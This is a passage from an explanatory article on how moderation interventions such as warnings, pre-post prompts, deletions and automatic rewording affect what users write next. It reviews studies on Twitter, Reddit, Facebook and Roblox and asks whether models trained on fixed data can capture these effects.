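# How moderation changes what users say next, and whether systems trained on fixed data can account for it

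## What moderation data record and what they leave out

Content moderation means checking what people write on an online service and acting on messages that break the rules. Social media platforms moderate posts and comments, and a chatbot does something similar when it refuses a request. The possible actions, called interventions, range from warning the author or suggesting a rewording, to hiding or deleting the message, to suspending or banning the author. On large platforms, software makes many of these decisions. A classifier, which is a program trained on examples, scores how likely each message is to break a rule, and a high enough score triggers an intervention. The system's policy is the rule that picks the intervention, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it.

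Engineers mostly judge automated moderation systems on how well they detect messages that break the rules. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) note in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that the usual measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the system flagged. Neither measure depends on what users do after their comments are deleted.

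### One insult, four reactions

In an invented example, a user named Dana tells another commenter in a thread about bicycles, "You're an idiot, learn to read." The system sends Dana a warning about personal attacks.

Dana may comply, either by apologizing or by carrying on without insults, which includes making the same argument with the insult removed. Dana may reword the insult to get it past the filter, for example by posting "1d10t". Dana may also escalate, with something nastier aimed at the commenter or the moderators, or leave the thread or the whole platform.

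A user who quits breaks no more rules, so a platform that tracks only its re-offense rate, the share of users who break a rule again after an intervention, will count a departure as a success. Users also react differently to the same intervention. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) followed nearly 34,000 users through a mass closure of communities on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic overall, but that average doesn't show that 15.6% of the users abandoned the platform or that a small group became markedly more toxic.

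### The same exchange in three records

How much of Dana's story survives depends on what somebody chose to store.

| | Labeled message | Interaction log without propensities | Log with propensities and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | "You're an idiot, learn to read." | Same | Same |
| Label | Personal attack | Personal attack | Personal attack |
| Author | Blank | User 5120 | User 5120 |
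| Intervention | Blank | Warning | Warning |
| Chance of that intervention | Blank | Blank | 70% (hide 20%, do nothing 10%) |
| Next message | Blank | "Fine, you're an 1d10t." | Same |
| Next 28 days | Blank | Blank | 11 comments, 1 more violation |

The first column is a row from a static dataset, a fixed collection of labeled messages gathered before the system being trained went into use. The row is useful for training a classifier to recognize personal attacks and for checking how often the classifier agrees with the human labelers. It doesn't include the warning or anything Dana did after it.

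An interaction log records what the user said, what the system did and what the user did next, all under one past policy. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages to chatbots into new requests, second attempts with feedback, second attempts without feedback, and praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were further attempts with feedback. If the same conversations were split into separate labeled prompts, nobody could see that one person was trying repeatedly to get something. An analyst can use such a log to count how many warned users reworded their requests, but that count doesn't establish whether the warning caused the rewording.

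The third record adds the propensity, the probability that the logging policy would choose the intervention it did. It also adds a 28-day follow-up, which catches slower reactions. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) compares labeled datasets with logs. Each entry in a labeled dataset is a pair $(x, y^*)$, an input and its correct answer, so any prediction can be scored against it. A log entry is $(x, y, \delta, p)$: the input, the action the system took, the feedback that followed and the propensity. Feedback exists only for the action taken. But if the log records that the old policy warned users 70% of the time and hid comments 20% of the time, an analyst can reweight the log to estimate how users would have reacted to a policy that hides comments more often.

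Datasets with accurately logged propensities are rarely public. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) presented the first public one, which came from Criteo, an advertising company.

Public moderation records can be enormous and still lack the information needed to study how users react. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must file a statement of reasons in an open database for each restriction they impose. The database held 2.8 billion statements by January 2024, according to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024). The format has fields for the date of the post, the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, and whether software made the decision. It has no fields for who the user was, what they did later, or how likely the decision was. Users are left unidentified because the law bars personal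 data from the statements, so nobody can connect a person's first deleted comment to their second. Platforms also leave out much of what the format does allow. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in a single optional field. Filling in those fields would add little to the study of users' reactions.

### Why moderated users look worse than they are

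Dana got a warning and reworded. What Dana would have done without the warning is a counterfactual, the outcome of a choice that nobody made. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses $R(1)$ for the outcome with the intervention and $R(0)$ for the outcome without it, so the average effect is $\mathbb{E}[R(1) - R(0)]$. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens for any one person.

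Comparing users who got a warning with users who did not is badly misleading, because worse messages attract more warnings. Suppose 1,000 people post mild insults and 1,000 post vicious ones. Without a warning, 10% of the mild group and 50% of the vicious group would insult someone again within a week. A warning cuts both rates by a fifth, to 8% and 40%. If the system warns 100 of the mild group and 900 of the vicious group, 368 of the 1,000 warned users (8 + 360) re-offend, compared with 140 of the 1,000 others (90 + 50). Warned users re-offend at more than twice the rate of the others, even though the warning helped in both groups.

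The viciousness of the message is a confounder because it affects both the intervention and the outcome. A randomized controlled trial, which platforms call an A/B test, removes this problem by assigning the intervention at random. If the platform warns a random half of each group, 240 warned users re-offend compared with 300 unwarned ones, which is the true reduction of a fifth. But such trials are awkward to run on moderation because, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note, having an unmoderated group means leaving up content that may hurt people, and malicious users could exploit the random assignment.

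Without a trial, even a very large log can leave the direction of an effect in doubt. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations with 25 chatbots for hostility toward the chatbot. Hostile messages followed 3.16% of the chatbots' apologies and 1.66% of their other replies. Across models, however, those that apologized more received less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47).

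Much of this probably reflects which users talked to which chatbot, and their mood. Once the researchers removed duplicate openings, the rate of harassment in first messages, before the chatbot had replied, was about fifteen times as high for the most harassed model as for the least. After a reply, it was about seven times as high. Within conversations, anger tends to persist from one message to the next. When Zeng and colleagues controlled for hostility in the user's previous message, the odds ratio for apologies (the odds of hostility after an apology divided by the odds after other replies) fell from 1.56 to 1.25. Their word-list detector was also noisy. Well under half of the messages it flagged in an audited sample were actually hostile, although a separate classifier found an association in the same direction. The log has no user identifiers, and users were not assigned to models entirely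 at random. Zeng and colleagues make no causal claim, and say that settling the question would take an A/B test.

Comparing the same people before and after moderation is better, but they may change for other reasons. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. After moderators removed a comment, its author swore less. But people may post their worst comment when they are angriest and then calm down whether or not moderators remove it.

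Srinivasan and colleagues got around this by using the delay before moderators removed a comment. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some people kept commenting after they had broken a rule but before the removal. The study compared each person's last comment during the delay with their first one after the removal, then compared that change with the change for a matched person whose comment had not yet been removed. Rule-breaking still fell, but the drop in swearing was no longer distinguishable from chance. The result covers only people who commented during the delay (775 matched pairs in other threads, 1,139 in the same thread) and then stayed on the forum, and people whose comments were removed left somewhat more often than other members.

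### Three ways to train a moderating system

The training methods differ in what they assume about the next message.

Supervised learning fits a classifier to labeled examples by minimizing its average error. This assumes that new messages will come from the same source as the old ones, whatever the system does with its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes this as an "immutable data-generating process". The assumption fails when users learn to write "1d10t" to get past a filter, because the filter has then changed the data it has to classify.

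A contextual bandit learns which action pays off in which situation. It observes a context (the message and perhaps something about the author), picks an action, receives a reward for that action alone and moves on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the defining condition as

$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, a_t) = p(w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the context at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. In words, the next message is a fresh draw that owes nothing to the last intervention. This doesn't make a bandit blind to reactions. If somebody defines the reward as "the user apologized", it can learn that warnings earn more apologies than deletions do. What it has no means to learn is that a deletion today makes next week's messages worse, because those messages arrive as new and unrelated cases.

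Real systems may not use the user's reaction as a reward. Meta has used a contextual bandit to adjust the scores that send posts to human reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes the reward as how strongly the post violates the rules, which doesn't depend on what Dana does next.

Sequential training, usually by reinforcement learning, drops the assumption that contexts arrive independently of the system. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) draws the line neatly: a bandit takes the sequence of contexts as given, while reinforcement learning tries to control it. The standard model is the Markov decision process, where

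$$P(s', r \mid s, a, h) = P(s', r \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $h$ everything that happened earlier, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. The next message now depends on the intervention, but the current state must contain everything relevant about the past. If a third warning has a different effect from a first, the state must include the number of earlier warnings, or the model will mispredict Dana's response.

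Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, call most existing moderation approaches "open-loop", meaning that decisions do not draw on feedback from the platform they affect. Their method plans several steps ahead and revises the plan as the platform changes. They tested it in simulations that used effect sizes from earlier research, so the tests still depended on earlier measurements of how people react to moderation.

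The choice of method is separate from the choice of data. Sequential training can run live or on a fixed log of whole user histories, and much of the dispute over static data is about which of these it needs.

### Two versions of the claim

*If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) argues that static datasets cannot capture how users react to moderation. The researchers fitted a simulated social network to Italian Twitter posts about COVID-19 vaccines and compared two ways of modelling a ban on the five worst spreaders of low-quality content. In the static version, they ran the simulation without a ban and then removed the five accounts' later posts from the record. In the dynamic version, they banned the accounts on day 186 and let the simulation continue. Two of the four methods they tried for choosing the five accounts worked well. With one of these, the static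 version predicted a drop of 0.075 in the daily share of low-quality content, but the dynamic ban produced a drop of only 0.059, about 21% less, because other users had reshared different low-quality content in the meantime. With the other effective method, the drop was 12% smaller than predicted.

That is a real gap, but most of the benefit survived, and the users in this experiment are programs that follow resharing rules, so they cannot take offense. Deleting rows from a finished record is also one of the crudest ways to use fixed data, so its failure is little evidence about richer records.

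The weaker form of the claim is that labeled messages alone cannot capture how users react to moderation. This is true almost by definition, as the blanks in the table's first column show, but it is unclear whether the missing part is large enough to matter.

Some fixed data can show how users react to moderation, so it is false to say that no fixed data can, however detailed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million Facebook comments without running an experiment. Facebook's software deleted comments that scored above a threshold and generally only hid those just below it. Comments just above and just below the threshold are nearly identical, so comparing what the users who wrote them did next comes close to a randomized trial.

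A narrower version of the strong form does hold. The Facebook comparison works only for comments near the threshold. More generally, Swaminathan and Joachims note that if the old policy never tried an action in a certain kind of case, learning from its log can fail even with unlimited data. A platform that has always deleted slurs has no record of how users behave when they get a warning instead. To find out, it has to use evidence from elsewhere or start sending warnings.

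## Warnings and suggested rewordings before a message is sent

Twitter, now called X, began testing such warnings in 2020. After a user pressed "Reply" but before the message was posted, Twitter prompted them to review it. They could then edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged.

When a warning or suggested rewording appears after a user presses "Reply", the original draft shows what they would have posted without the intervention. Researchers rarely have this kind of counterfactual, and they don't have one for anything the user writes afterwards.

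### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico ran the main trial while working at Twitter and describe it in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022). From February 26 to April 8, 2021, Twitter's software looked for English replies that scored above a set threshold on a classifier for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. The classifier was a version of BERT, an early language model, that Twitter had trained further on human-labeled tweets. The first time a user wrote a reply above the threshold, the software randomly assigned them to the prompt group or the control group, and the assignment lasted for the whole six weeks. The 109,501 users in the prompt group saw at most two prompts a day, and the 109,551 in the control group saw none.

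The trial depended on an accurate classifier, because people have little reason to reconsider a harmless joke. Twitter's blog post *Tweeting with consideration* describes early prompts that often failed to distinguish offensive language from sarcasm and friendly banter. Before the 2021 trial, the researchers had five annotators judge each of 1,929 flagged replies, and the majority called 95% of them toxic. That is good precision, but it doesn't measure how much abuse the classifier missed.

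Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, canceled 9% and revised 22%. Katsaros and colleagues compared the draft and final version of 100 revised replies and found that most of the revisions weren't improvements. Scaled to 100 prompts, their labels give roughly the following breakdown.

| What the user did | Per 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Canceled it | 9 |
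| Removed swearing or an attack | 8 |
| Edited it, but left the offensive part alone | 5 |
| Disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks | 4 |
| Abbreviated a swear word | 2 |
| Swapped one attack for another | 2 |
| Added an attack | Under 1 |

About 17 prompts in 100 led users to send a milder reply or none. The breakdown of the revisions is uncertain because it rests on 100 replies from the first week, and the three researchers who labeled them did not always agree. One found that profanity had been removed from 28% of the replies, while the others found 36% and 37%. A separate group of annotators, who did not see the drafts, judged 34% of 1,113 revised replies to be inoffensive. That is about 7 in every 100 prompts, so the two estimates are close.

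BBC News' *Twitter tells users to be nice and think twice before replying* reported Twitter's finding that prompts in its 2020 test led 34% of people to revise their reply or not send it. The equivalent figure in the 2021 trial is 31%, but nearly half of that consists of revisions that left the reply as offensive as before or made it worse. A platform that counts every edit as a success will therefore greatly overestimate how well its prompt works.

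The prompt also became less effective with repetition. Users canceled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. The first-prompt rate was the same for people who went on to write five or more flagged replies as for people who wrote only one.

### Later posts and other people's replies

Over the six weeks, users in the prompt group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. Their total number of replies did not fall, so there is no sign that the prompts discouraged them from replying in general.

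Offensive replies fell by only 6%, even though about 17% of prompts worked, because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. Control users sent 6.2 offensive replies each but wrote only about two that qualified for a prompt, and the limit of two prompts a day presumably explains part of the gap. Users in the prompt group wrote 1.94 qualifying replies each. If 16% of those ended up canceled or inoffensive, that removes about 0.3 offensive replies per user. Control users wrote 2.06 qualifying replies each, so the prompt group also wrote about 0.1 fewer. Together these match the observed drop of 0.4. By this rough estimate, about three quarters of the drop came from prompted replies that were canceled or made inoffensive, and the rest from offensive replies that people never wrote.

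The later effect looks larger when the threshold for flagged replies is higher. In the prompt group, 39,731 users wrote at least two flagged replies, 4.3% fewer than the 41,532 in the control group. For at least five flagged replies, the gap was 12.9%. (The discussion in *Reconsidering Tweets* gives 20%, which doesn't match the paper's own counts.) Small drops compound, so the wider gap doesn't show that the prompts grew more effective over time. If the first drop of 4.3% had repeated at each of the four steps from one flagged reply to five, the gap would have reached 16%, so the extra effect at each step was, if anything, shrinking. And because a classifier counted the flagged replies, users who had learned to evade it would also look like improved users.

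Twitter called the result "a broader and sustained change in user behavior", but "sustained" overstates it. The prompt group received prompts throughout the six weeks, and the trial did not measure users' behavior after the prompts stopped.

Even with a dataset of every draft and every edit, measuring the later effect of prompts requires a control group. Of the people who got a prompt, 64% never triggered another one, but 62% of the control group never wrote a second flagged reply either. The effect is the difference, which is less than two percentage points. Without the control group, the whole 64% could be mistaken for the effect of the prompts. The dataset would also have no record of replies that people decided not to type at all.

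The trial also found a small effect on other people. When users outside the trial answered flagged replies, 2.9% of their answers to the prompt group were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the control group, a relative drop of 5.8% (p = 0.02). A dataset of prompted posts omits these answers because other people wrote them. Even with the answers included, the cause is hard to determine. Prompted users had toned down some replies and withdrawn others, so the drop may have come from milder wording or from the absence of some of the most provocative replies.

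### Blocking a draft on Reddit

Twitter's users could ignore the prompt, but Reddit has tried a firmer version that can block a post until the user fixes it. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues tested this feature in 33 Reddit forums (*Post Guidance for Online Communities*, 2024). Each forum's volunteer moderators write rules, and the software checks a draft against them as the user types. On AskReddit, for example, every title has to end with a question mark, and the feature can block a post until the user adds one. Many of the rules deal with format or topic, so the results apply only loosely to insults.

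In July and August 2023, 97,616 people opened the posting page in one of these forums. The software gave a random half of them the guidance, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days. The control group started 85,421 posts and submitted 53,500, of which 23,268 stayed up. The guidance group started 80,593 and submitted 46,522, of which 24,527 stayed up. People with the guidance therefore submitted 13% fewer posts but had 5.8% more that survived moderation. The guidance had no clear effect on how often people returned to the forum.

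Some people with the guidance fixed their drafts, but the group also abandoned 42% of the posts they started, compared with 37% in the control group. An analyst who had only the submitted posts would see better posts but couldn't tell the two reactions apart.

Some users may have changed their posts only enough to get past the automatic filter. AutoModerator, Reddit's filter, removed 35% fewer posts and comments from people with the guidance, while human moderators removed about as many as before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the guidance taught some people how to get past AutoModerator, since the guidance and AutoModerator often use similar rules. To check, they looked only at people who submitted at least one post, and found 17.7% more removals by moderators in the guidance group. This fits their suspicion but is weak evidence, because the guidance had changed who submitted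 anything. The submitters with guidance were also active on 14% more days than the other submitters, so they may have been keener users with more posts for moderators to remove.

### Warnings that an account may be next

Researchers outside a platform cannot add a prompt to its posting page, but they can send messages to its users. For *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) tweeted at people who had already used hateful language, hoping to change what they wrote next.

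The researchers needed people who would find a threat of suspension believable, so they looked for users who had just seen someone they followed get suspended. On July 21, 2020, they downloaded 600,000 recent tweets that contained at least one word from a dictionary of hateful terms. From the accounts that posted these tweets, they picked 5,754 that were less than seven months old, because they expected Twitter to suspend new accounts more often, and saved their follower lists. Within two weeks, Twitter had suspended 59 of the accounts. The researchers dropped those with missing lists or too few suitable followers, which left 27. These had 4,327 followers who used a hateful term in at least 3% of their own tweets.

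The researchers randomly assigned these followers to receive one of six messages or to a control group that received none. Each message named the suspended account and gave hateful language as the suspected reason. The messages stressed the consequences of a suspension, the credibility of the threat or the legitimacy of the sender, each in a strong and a weak form. According to *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021), the threats ranged from a temporary suspension to the permanent loss of posts, friends and followers. The most polite message included the words "you have every right to express yourself". Everyone in the control group also followed a suspended account, so the trial measures the effect of the message rather than the suspension.

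In the week after a warning, the share of a user's tweets that contained hateful language fell by 0.007 from an average of about 0.07, which is the 10% reduction reported in headlines. The average participant posted eight tweets a day, so this amounts to about 0.4 fewer hateful tweets per person that week. The effect is small, but the intervention was a single tweet from a stranger with about 100 followers. The effect had disappeared after a month.

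The polite message had the largest effect, a drop of perhaps 15% to 20%, but Yildirim and colleagues caution that the strong and weak versions did not differ reliably within any of the three pairs. Neither message about the consequences of suspension had an effect distinguishable from zero on its own, which counts somewhat against the idea that fear of punishment caused the drop. The researchers suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language, much the same explanation that Twitter's researchers had in mind for their prompt.

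None of the tests showed warned users becoming more hateful on average, but some users did get angry. In Popular Science's *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*, Yildirim said that the warnings drew more than 200 responses, with some people insisting on their right to say what they liked and others wanting to know which tweets had caused the warning. The researchers point out that an official warning from Twitter might provoke more resentment than a stranger's tweet does.

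A longer intervention doesn't necessarily have a longer-lasting effect. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities to invite people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot about it. In this trial of 893 people, toxic behavior over the following month did not change significantly compared with a control group.

### Rewordings written by a machine

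A warning prompt leaves users to reword the message themselves. A language model can suggest rewordings, which raises the question of whether people use them.

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired each of 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws for an online chat. In a random set of the conversations, one partner had an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. On every other turn, the assistant held that person's message before it was sent and offered three alternatives. One restated the other partner's point, one acknowledged that the other partner's view was legitimate, and one was a politer version of the original. The user could choose or edit any of these, or send the original. Unlike a moderation filter, the assistant offered rewordings regardless of a message's tone, so many of the messages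 it reworded were presumably harmless already.

People accepted a suggested rewording 1,798 times out of 2,742, or about two-thirds of the time. (The paper also refers to 899 original messages that users replaced, exactly half of 1,798, so the larger totals may count each exchange once for each partner. That would not change the acceptance rate.) The rewordings people chose contained more positive emotion, more hedging and more acknowledgment of the other side than the originals, but the topics stayed the same.

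The partners saw only the final messages. In conversations with at least one intervention, they rated conversation quality 4 percentage points higher than people in similar control conversations did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect and listen to political opponents, and about 6 points higher when the conversation included all four planned interventions. The users of the assistant also became more willing to listen to opponents, but they didn't find the conversation any better. Neither group's views on gun laws changed more than the control group's.

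The figures by number of interventions compare people whose conversations lasted equally long, so they are reliable only if the assistant had no effect on who stayed. Argyle and colleagues ran several tests that support this assumption, but the figures depend heavily on it because only 44% of participants were in conversations that reached the full length. When the researchers contacted participants again after nearly three months, they found no lasting effect. The outcomes were also answers to survey questions, so they do not measure whether people wrote more politely once the assistant was gone, which is what matters for moderation.

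A later experiment did look at what people did next, specifically whom they chose to talk to. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, put 711 people into small groups to discuss a divisive political topic and let them switch groups between rounds. The groups became less segregated by opinion when a language model suggested messages that took the other members' perspectives into account, but segregation hardly changed when the suggestions were built around the user's own stance. The effect appeared even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions.

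To test whether the idea alone was enough, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they told participants to use the same approach in their own words, without the software. They found no detectable effect on segregation. People seem to have less trouble knowing what a considerate message looks like than writing one in the middle of an argument.

### Rewriting without asking

In *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), the gaming platform Roblox announced that its software would automatically rewrite profanity in players' chat messages, without giving the sender a choice. Its filter previously replaced forbidden text with hash marks, which made conversations hard to follow during a game. Now a message like "Hurry tf up!" might reach the other players as "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat is notified when a message has been rephrased. The original still counts as a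 violation, and players who keep swearing face the same penalties as before.

The announcement includes a 5% reduction in filtered messages and a 6% reduction in penalties that follow from abuse reports, but both figures come from the previous year's experiments with notifications and time-outs, which temporarily stop a player from chatting, and not from rewriting. Roblox expects rewriting to teach players the rules by showing them what language is acceptable, but it offered no data for this at launch. Rewriting could also have the opposite effect, because a player whose swearing comes out as a usable message has less reason to rephrase it than one whose message turns into hash marks.

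The rewriting also makes insults harder to measure, because a record of the messages that other players saw leaves out the insults the software rewrote. Suppose that players type 100 insults in a week and the software rewrites 80 of them, so the record contains 20. A few months later the software has improved and catches 95% of insults, but the players have become careless and now type 200. The record now contains 10 insults, half as many as before, even though players are typing twice as many.

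### Keeping the draft as well as the message

The same problem affects any system trained on the sent messages. Suppose Dana, from the bicycle thread, types "You're an idiot, learn to read," and the platform posts "I think you may have misread that." A dataset of posted messages labels this as civil. A classifier can safely learn from that label what civil text looks like, but a model that predicts which users need a warning would wrongly learn that Dana is polite. A model trained to imitate human conversation would learn a machine's phrasing as if a person had written it. If the commenter gives a friendly reply, they are responding to words Dana did not choose.

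Argyle and colleagues could measure how much their GPT-3 assistant had changed the tone of conversations about gun laws only because they had kept the 899 original messages. They could not have told from the final messages alone whether the participants or GPT-3 had made the conversations courteous.

A useful record includes the draft, the wording the system offered, what the user did with the offer, and the message that was sent. People often turn down the suggested wording, and if the record leaves it out, someone who rejected a politer version looks the same as someone who never saw one. Huq and colleagues logged every suggestion along with every message, so they could tell that many participants had barely used the suggestions. Automatic rewriting produces a poorer record even when the platform keeps both versions, because the user makes no choice and the record doesn't show whether they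 would have agreed to the change.

Even a draft is only partial evidence of what somebody meant. In one of Roblox's examples, a player breaks the profanity rule with friendly intentions, swearing while warning a friend about a monster behind them. Drafts may also change once people know that software will clean them up, since some players will type whatever they like and others will test the filter for fun.

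Keeping drafts also has a drawback for users, because it means storing messages they decided not to send. On Twitter, these would include the 9% of prompted replies that people canceled after reconsidering.

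## Deleting comments on Facebook and hiding them on Nextdoor

People almost always notice a prompt shown before they post, but they may never find out that a platform later deleted their comment or hid it from most readers. In 2022, Facebook's software warned authors when it deleted a comment for inciting violence, but did not notify them when it hid one. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, has also tested hiding offensive messages without telling their authors.

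### Two thresholds on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million public Facebook comments in English, posted by adults in the United States from June 1 to August 31, 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, the software hid the comment, so readers saw it only if they changed a setting to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment, leaving no sign of it for other readers, and warned the author. If the author had recently broken a rule, they also could not post for a day.

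A plain comparison of moderated and unmoderated users is confounded, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which looks only at comments close to a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80. In the bicycle thread, Dana writes "Someone should run you off the road," which scores 0.801, and another user, Sam, writes "I hope a truck gets you," which scores 0.799. The software deletes Dana's comment and only hides Sam's. Their scores differ by just 0.002, which is no reason to expect them to behave differently next week. Across thousands of users like them, the difference in what the two groups do next is the effect of deletion.

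Facebook deleted some comments that scored below its deletion threshold, for example after readers reported them, and other systems prevented the deletion of some that scored above it. Crossing the threshold therefore raised the chance of deletion but did not guarantee it, which makes this a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity.

For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of the threshold. They measured how sharply the share of deleted comments jumps at the threshold, and how sharply the number of later interventions jumps there (meaning comments by the same user that Facebook went on to hide or delete). Then they divided the jump in later interventions by the jump in deletions:

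$$\text{effect} = \frac{E[Y \mid S = t^{+}] - E[Y \mid S = t^{-}]}{E[X \mid S = t^{+}] - E[X \mid S = t^{-}]}$$

$S$ is the comment's score, and $t^{+}$ and $t^{-}$ are scores just above and just below the threshold. $X$ is 1 if Facebook deleted the comment and 0 if not, $Y$ is the number of later interventions, and $E$ is the average.

An invented example shows why the researchers had to divide the difference in later interventions by the difference in deletion rates. Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 60% of those just above it. Crossing the threshold then changes the outcome for only 40 comments in every 100. If users just above the threshold average 0.183 later interventions and users just below it average 0.230, the difference is 0.047. Only 40 users in every 100 can have produced that difference, so the average effect on them is 0.047 ÷ 0.40, or about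 0.12 fewer later interventions. The estimate applies only to comments like those 40, not to ones Facebook would have deleted or left up on either side of the threshold.

Very few comments score exactly at the threshold, so the researchers had to include some with scores further away. A wider range provides more data but makes the comments on the two sides less alike, so they gave each comment less weight the further its score was from the threshold.

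The method would fail if users could see their scores and reword a comment until it scored below the threshold. That would produce an excess of comments just below the threshold, and the researchers found none. They also repeated the analysis on users' behavior before the comment, which its deletion could not have affected, and found no jump at the threshold.

### What people did after a deletion

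The table gives the estimates for "first offenders", meaning users with no recent violation, who got a warning but no suspension. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Days since the comment | Change in later interventions | Change in comments and posts written |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| 14 | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) |
| 21 | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) |
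| 28 | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) |

These are large effects for a single deleted comment. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23 interventions over the next seven days, so deletion roughly halved that number. They also wrote about 13 comments and posts, so the drop of 4.55 is about a third.

Some of the improvement in the first week may come from people writing less. If the missing comments would have been as bad as the rest, a one-third drop in comments would account for about 0.08 of the 0.117 reduction in interventions.

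Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the drop in rule-breaking lasted while the drop in commenting faded, so deletion put people off breaking the rules without putting them off Facebook. The rule-breaking half of this is well supported, with one qualification. The counts are cumulative, so the 28-day figure includes the first week. Of the total drop of about 0.19, some 0.12 came in the first seven days and only 0.07 or 0.08 in the three weeks after that. Users didn't make up for the violations they had skipped, but the weekly effect shrank a lot. (The subtraction is rough, because the number of users falls from 162,149 in the 7-day estimate to 60,175 in the 28-day one.)

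The evidence that commenting recovered is weak. The 28-day estimate ranges from 10 fewer comments to 6 more, so users may have caught up completely by then, or they may never have made up the 4.55 comments they lost in the first week.

For repeat offenders, deletion came with the one-day suspension, and the researchers excluded that day from the follow-up. These users had 0.28 fewer interventions over 28 days (interval 0.07 to 0.48 fewer). The estimates are too uncertain to show whether their commenting changed. All these intervention counts come from Facebook's own enforcement, so users who evaded detection would appear to have improved, as in Twitter's trial.

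Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on later interventions. Among 723,278 first offenders near the hiding threshold, later interventions changed by 0.007 over seven days, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. This estimate is precise enough to rule out a drop even a tenth as large as the one after deletion. But it applies to the milder comments near the lower threshold, and hiding a more serious threat might have a different effect. Facebook was already hiding most comments just below the deletion threshold, so the deletion estimate compares deleting a comment with hiding it, not with leaving it alone. If hiding has some effect on comments that bad, the full effect of deletion is larger than the table shows.

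### Other people in the thread

Deletion also seems to have calmed the conversation around the comment. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at that point, it led to 0.95 fewer interventions on later comments, compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. These threads also had 13 fewer comments, compared with an average of 28.

When the researchers excluded the original author's other comments in the thread, the drop in interventions was still 0.88. So most of the drop came from other people, who had received no warning and could not see that Facebook had deleted anything.

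This is somewhat puzzling, because without the deletion Facebook would usually have hidden the comment, so few of these people would have read it anyway. Hiding comments at the lower threshold also had no detectable effect on threads. Perhaps the warned author stops arguing, which leaves everyone else with less to answer. The study doesn't trace who was replying to whom, so it can't confirm this.

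For threads with more than 20 comments, the estimate ranges from 3 fewer interventions to nearly 8 more, which is too wide to show whether there was an effect.

### What the log could and could not show

The causal evidence here came from an ordinary log of each comment's score, what the software did with the comment, who wrote it, and what that person did over the following weeks.

The reweighting method that Swaminathan and Joachims use doesn't suit a log of decisions made by a strict threshold, because comments with the same score always get the same action. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing comments just above and just below the threshold, but its estimate then holds only at the threshold.

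With the invented threshold of 0.80, an analyst could make a good guess at what would happen if Facebook lowered it to 0.79. The effect of lowering it to 0.50 would be harder to predict, because comments with scores near 0.50 are milder, and the people who wrote them might find deletion unfair and react with anger. Facebook also deletes nearly every comment that scores 0.99, which leaves very few similar comments up for comparison. A platform that occasionally changed its thresholds and recorded when it did so would get estimates at several thresholds instead of one.

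### Two trials on Nextdoor

Nextdoor's members join with their real names and home addresses and talk to people who live nearby. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 members split evenly between a test group and a control group. Katsaros had also led the trial of Twitter's prompt.

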